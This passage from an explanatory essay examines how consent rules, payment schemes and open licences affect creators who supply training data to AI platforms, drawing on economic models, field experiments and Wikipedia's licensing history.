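A company can also ask about each use separately. An Etsy seller might let the company use listings to detect fraud but refuse to help it build an image generator. A company that relies on consent under the GDPR generally has to ask separately for each purpose. But each extra question reduces the number of people who agree to every use. If half of contributors agree to each of three uses, and their answers are unrelated, only one in eight agrees to all three. In practice, people who agree to one use are probably more likely to agree to the others, so the loss would be smaller. The company also has to ask again when it thinks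 of a new use, and people who have left the site may never see the question.

None of these designs is permanent if the company can change it, as Anthropic changed its default in 2025. A consent rule is more credible when it is part of the licence, so that the company has no right to the data until the contributor agrees.

### When payment leaves creators worse off

Payment makes contributing worthwhile for some people who expect unwelcome reuse, but a flat rate is less likely to be enough for those with the most to lose. In the earlier example of experts and casual users, paying everyone 2 points after the change of terms would raise participation from 50% to 70%. Experts would still make up only 29% of contributors, compared with 47% before the change.

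Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, study a platform whose own AI makes content from whatever creators agree to share. Users divide their attention between the creators and the AI in proportion to quality. The platform pays out a fraction ρ of its AI revenue to the creators who share, in proportion to how much each contributes. A creator gains by sharing if

ρ > x / (x + X + αS)

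Here x is the quality of the creator's own work, X is the total quality of everyone else's work, S is the part of X that others have shared, and α measures how efficiently the AI uses shared work. Strong creators need a higher rate because they have more attention to lose to a better AI.

Suppose one creator has a quality of 30, fourteen others have 5 each, α is 0.5, and the platform offers 25% of its AI revenue. Before anyone shares, a small creator needs a rate above 5% and accepts, while the large creator needs more than 30% and refuses. Once all the small creators have shared, the AI is already a serious competitor, and withholding one person's work weakens it less. The large creator's threshold falls to about 22%, so that creator shares too.

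Everyone ends up worse off. If users bring in $100 in total, the large creator's income falls from $30 before the AI existed to $22.50, and each small creator's falls from $5 to $3.75. No creator can gain by pulling out alone, and the large creator would earn only $22.20 by doing so. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this chain of decisions to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a bad result for all.

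At a rate of 15%, the large creator would keep refusing, and the AI would learn only from the others. Paying too little can therefore exclude the best work. The example holds quality and traffic fixed. In the full model, creators can also improve their work, and in simulations higher rates encourage them to do so. The rate needed to persuade everyone falls as the number of creators grows, so a very large platform could obtain all their work for a small share of its revenue.

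### When payment replaces customers

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) examines how a platform sets prices. The model has two creators, one better than the other, and buyers with different tastes. Each buyer chooses between a creator's work and that of an AI trained on both creators, which can match any taste exactly. The platform sets one price for creators' work and another for the AI's.

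Without payment for training, creators earn only from sales. If the weaker creator sells too little to cover the cost of staying, she leaves and takes her training data with her, and the AI gets worse. The platform therefore keeps the price of creators' work low enough for her to break even.

Payment removes that restraint. Once the weaker creator's share of AI revenue covers her costs, she will stay even if she sells nothing. The platform can then raise the price of creators' work and push buyers towards the AI, which earns the platform more per sale. The table shows the result for Luo and colleagues' illustrative values, converted to an invented scale of 1,000 buyers and dollar prices. Creators receive 30% of the revenue from their own sales and, with payment, 30% of AI revenue split equally between them.

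| | Without payment | With payment |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | $35 | $62.50 |
| Price of AI work | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker creator's buyers | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's buyers | 349 | 75 |
| AI's buyers | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $516 | $7,631 |
| Stronger creator's income | $3,675 | $9,038 |
| Platform's income | $42,892 | $38,894 |

Paying creators makes the AI no better or cheaper, but raises its share of buyers from 60% to 92.5%. Both creators earn more, so they might welcome the arrangement. Buyers lose, because creators' work costs more and the AI's price cancels out all the benefit they get from it. In this example the platform also loses, so it would pay creators only if the law required it.

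The loss of sales could matter more for human feedback than one would expect from the creators' higher income. With payment, the number of buyers who choose a person's work and might review it falls from 398 to 75. The weaker creator no longer learns what customers like, and the platform no longer learns what they think of her work.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that creators take their data with them when they leave. Luo and colleagues have in mind a training licence that needs renewal or a platform that needs new work. A company with a perpetual licence like Etsy's has less reason to protect sellers' sales for the sake of training data, even if it pays them nothing, so paying them would make less difference.

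The model also has only two creators, each of whom supplies a large part of the data. A platform with millions of creators would be unlikely to adjust its prices to keep one. The model treats the creators' quality as fixed, so it cannot show whether a creator without customers would keep making new work. An equal split gives such a creator little reason to improve it.

Luo and colleagues test some of their other assumptions. If the AI is hard to direct, buyers return to the creators, but in the example the weaker creator regains no sales until prompting is as much of a burden to each buyer as paying another $36. The equal split also matters, because if payment depends on quality and some creators' data add little to the AI, those creators may earn too little to stay.

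In both models, the platform sets the rate before creators decide and cannot cut it after training, but real platforms often can. A renewable licence protects creators better than a perpetual one because they can refuse to renew after a cut. Unsplash+ avoids the problem by paying for pictures that its licence prohibits using for machine learning.

### Small payments and voluntary motives

Payment can also weaken people's other reasons for contributing. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini sent Israeli school students door to door to collect for charity. Unpaid students collected an average of 239 shekels. Those promised 1% of what they collected, paid from separate funds, averaged 154, and those promised 10% averaged 219. The small reward seems to have made students treat collecting as a badly paid job rather than a good deed.

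Rewards do not always destroy a voluntary motive to contribute. People who give blood already have a strong voluntary motive, yet in *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (2013), Lacetera, Macis and Slonim reviewed field evidence on gifts and other rewards and found that 18 of 19 had increased donations.

Online communities may be especially sensitive to payment, because members care what others think of them. Sun, Dong and McIntyre (2017), in *Motivation of User-Generated Content*, studied a review site that began paying for reviews. Members with few friends on the site wrote more, while well-connected members wrote less. If the well-connected members were also the most experienced, payment could increase the number of reviews while making them less useful.

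Most contributors could be paid only a little. If Reddit passed on the entire $60 million a year from its Google licence, each of its 52.6 million logged-in daily users would receive about $1.14 a year. Giving it all to the most useful 1% would raise that to $114 each, enough to notice, but Reddit would have to decide whose contributions were most useful. Recognition may be a cheaper way to keep volunteers. *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) describes an experiment on the German-language Wikipedia in which randomly chosen newcomers received a symbolic award. About 20% more of them were still active the following month than in a group without awards.

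### Wikipedia's open licence

Wikipedia's volunteers have always allowed anyone to reuse their articles, even for profit. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, does not own the text. The volunteers publish it under the same type of irrevocable Creative Commons licence as Stack Overflow's posts, so the foundation cannot later reserve the articles for paying customers. Volunteers can also copy everything and start a rival site. Many Spanish-language editors did so in 2002 after hearing that Wikipedia might carry advertising.

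Wikipedia has changed its licence once in a way that affected old articles, moving in 2009 from a free licence designed for software manuals to Creative Commons. The old licence allowed reuse under later versions, and its publisher had released a version that permitted the switch. The foundation also put the change to a vote of its volunteers. More than 17,000 voted, with about three-quarters in favour and a tenth against. Reusers still had to give credit and share their adaptations, the conditions that contributors had most reason to care about.

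In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation began selling Wikimedia Enterprise. Customers pay for fast, reliable delivery of articles in a convenient format, while the articles themselves remain free. Google was one of the first customers, and in January 2026 the foundation also named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners. Some volunteers worried in 2021 about a charity selling services to large technology companies, but the service does not seem to have provoked anything like the deletions at Stack Overflow.

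Editors have objected more strongly to AI on Wikipedia itself than to the sale of faster access to its content, apparently because they care more about what readers see under Wikipedia's name. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation paused a test of AI-written summaries at the top of articles after many editors condemned it.

Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, found no fall in edits or editor numbers across twelve language editions of Wikipedia in the initial period after ChatGPT's release. But Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, found that among new, popular articles, those most similar to what ChatGPT could write lost more edits and views than the others. The Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views fell by about 8% in 2025 compared with the same months of 2024, which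 could eventually mean fewer new editors.

Stable terms do not guarantee a stable supply of volunteers. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia fell for years after 2007, even though its articles were already free to reuse. Halfaker and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, attributed much of that fall to strict rules and automated tools that drove newcomers away. Stack Overflow's open licence gave programmers no reason to keep asking questions there once a chatbot could answer them.
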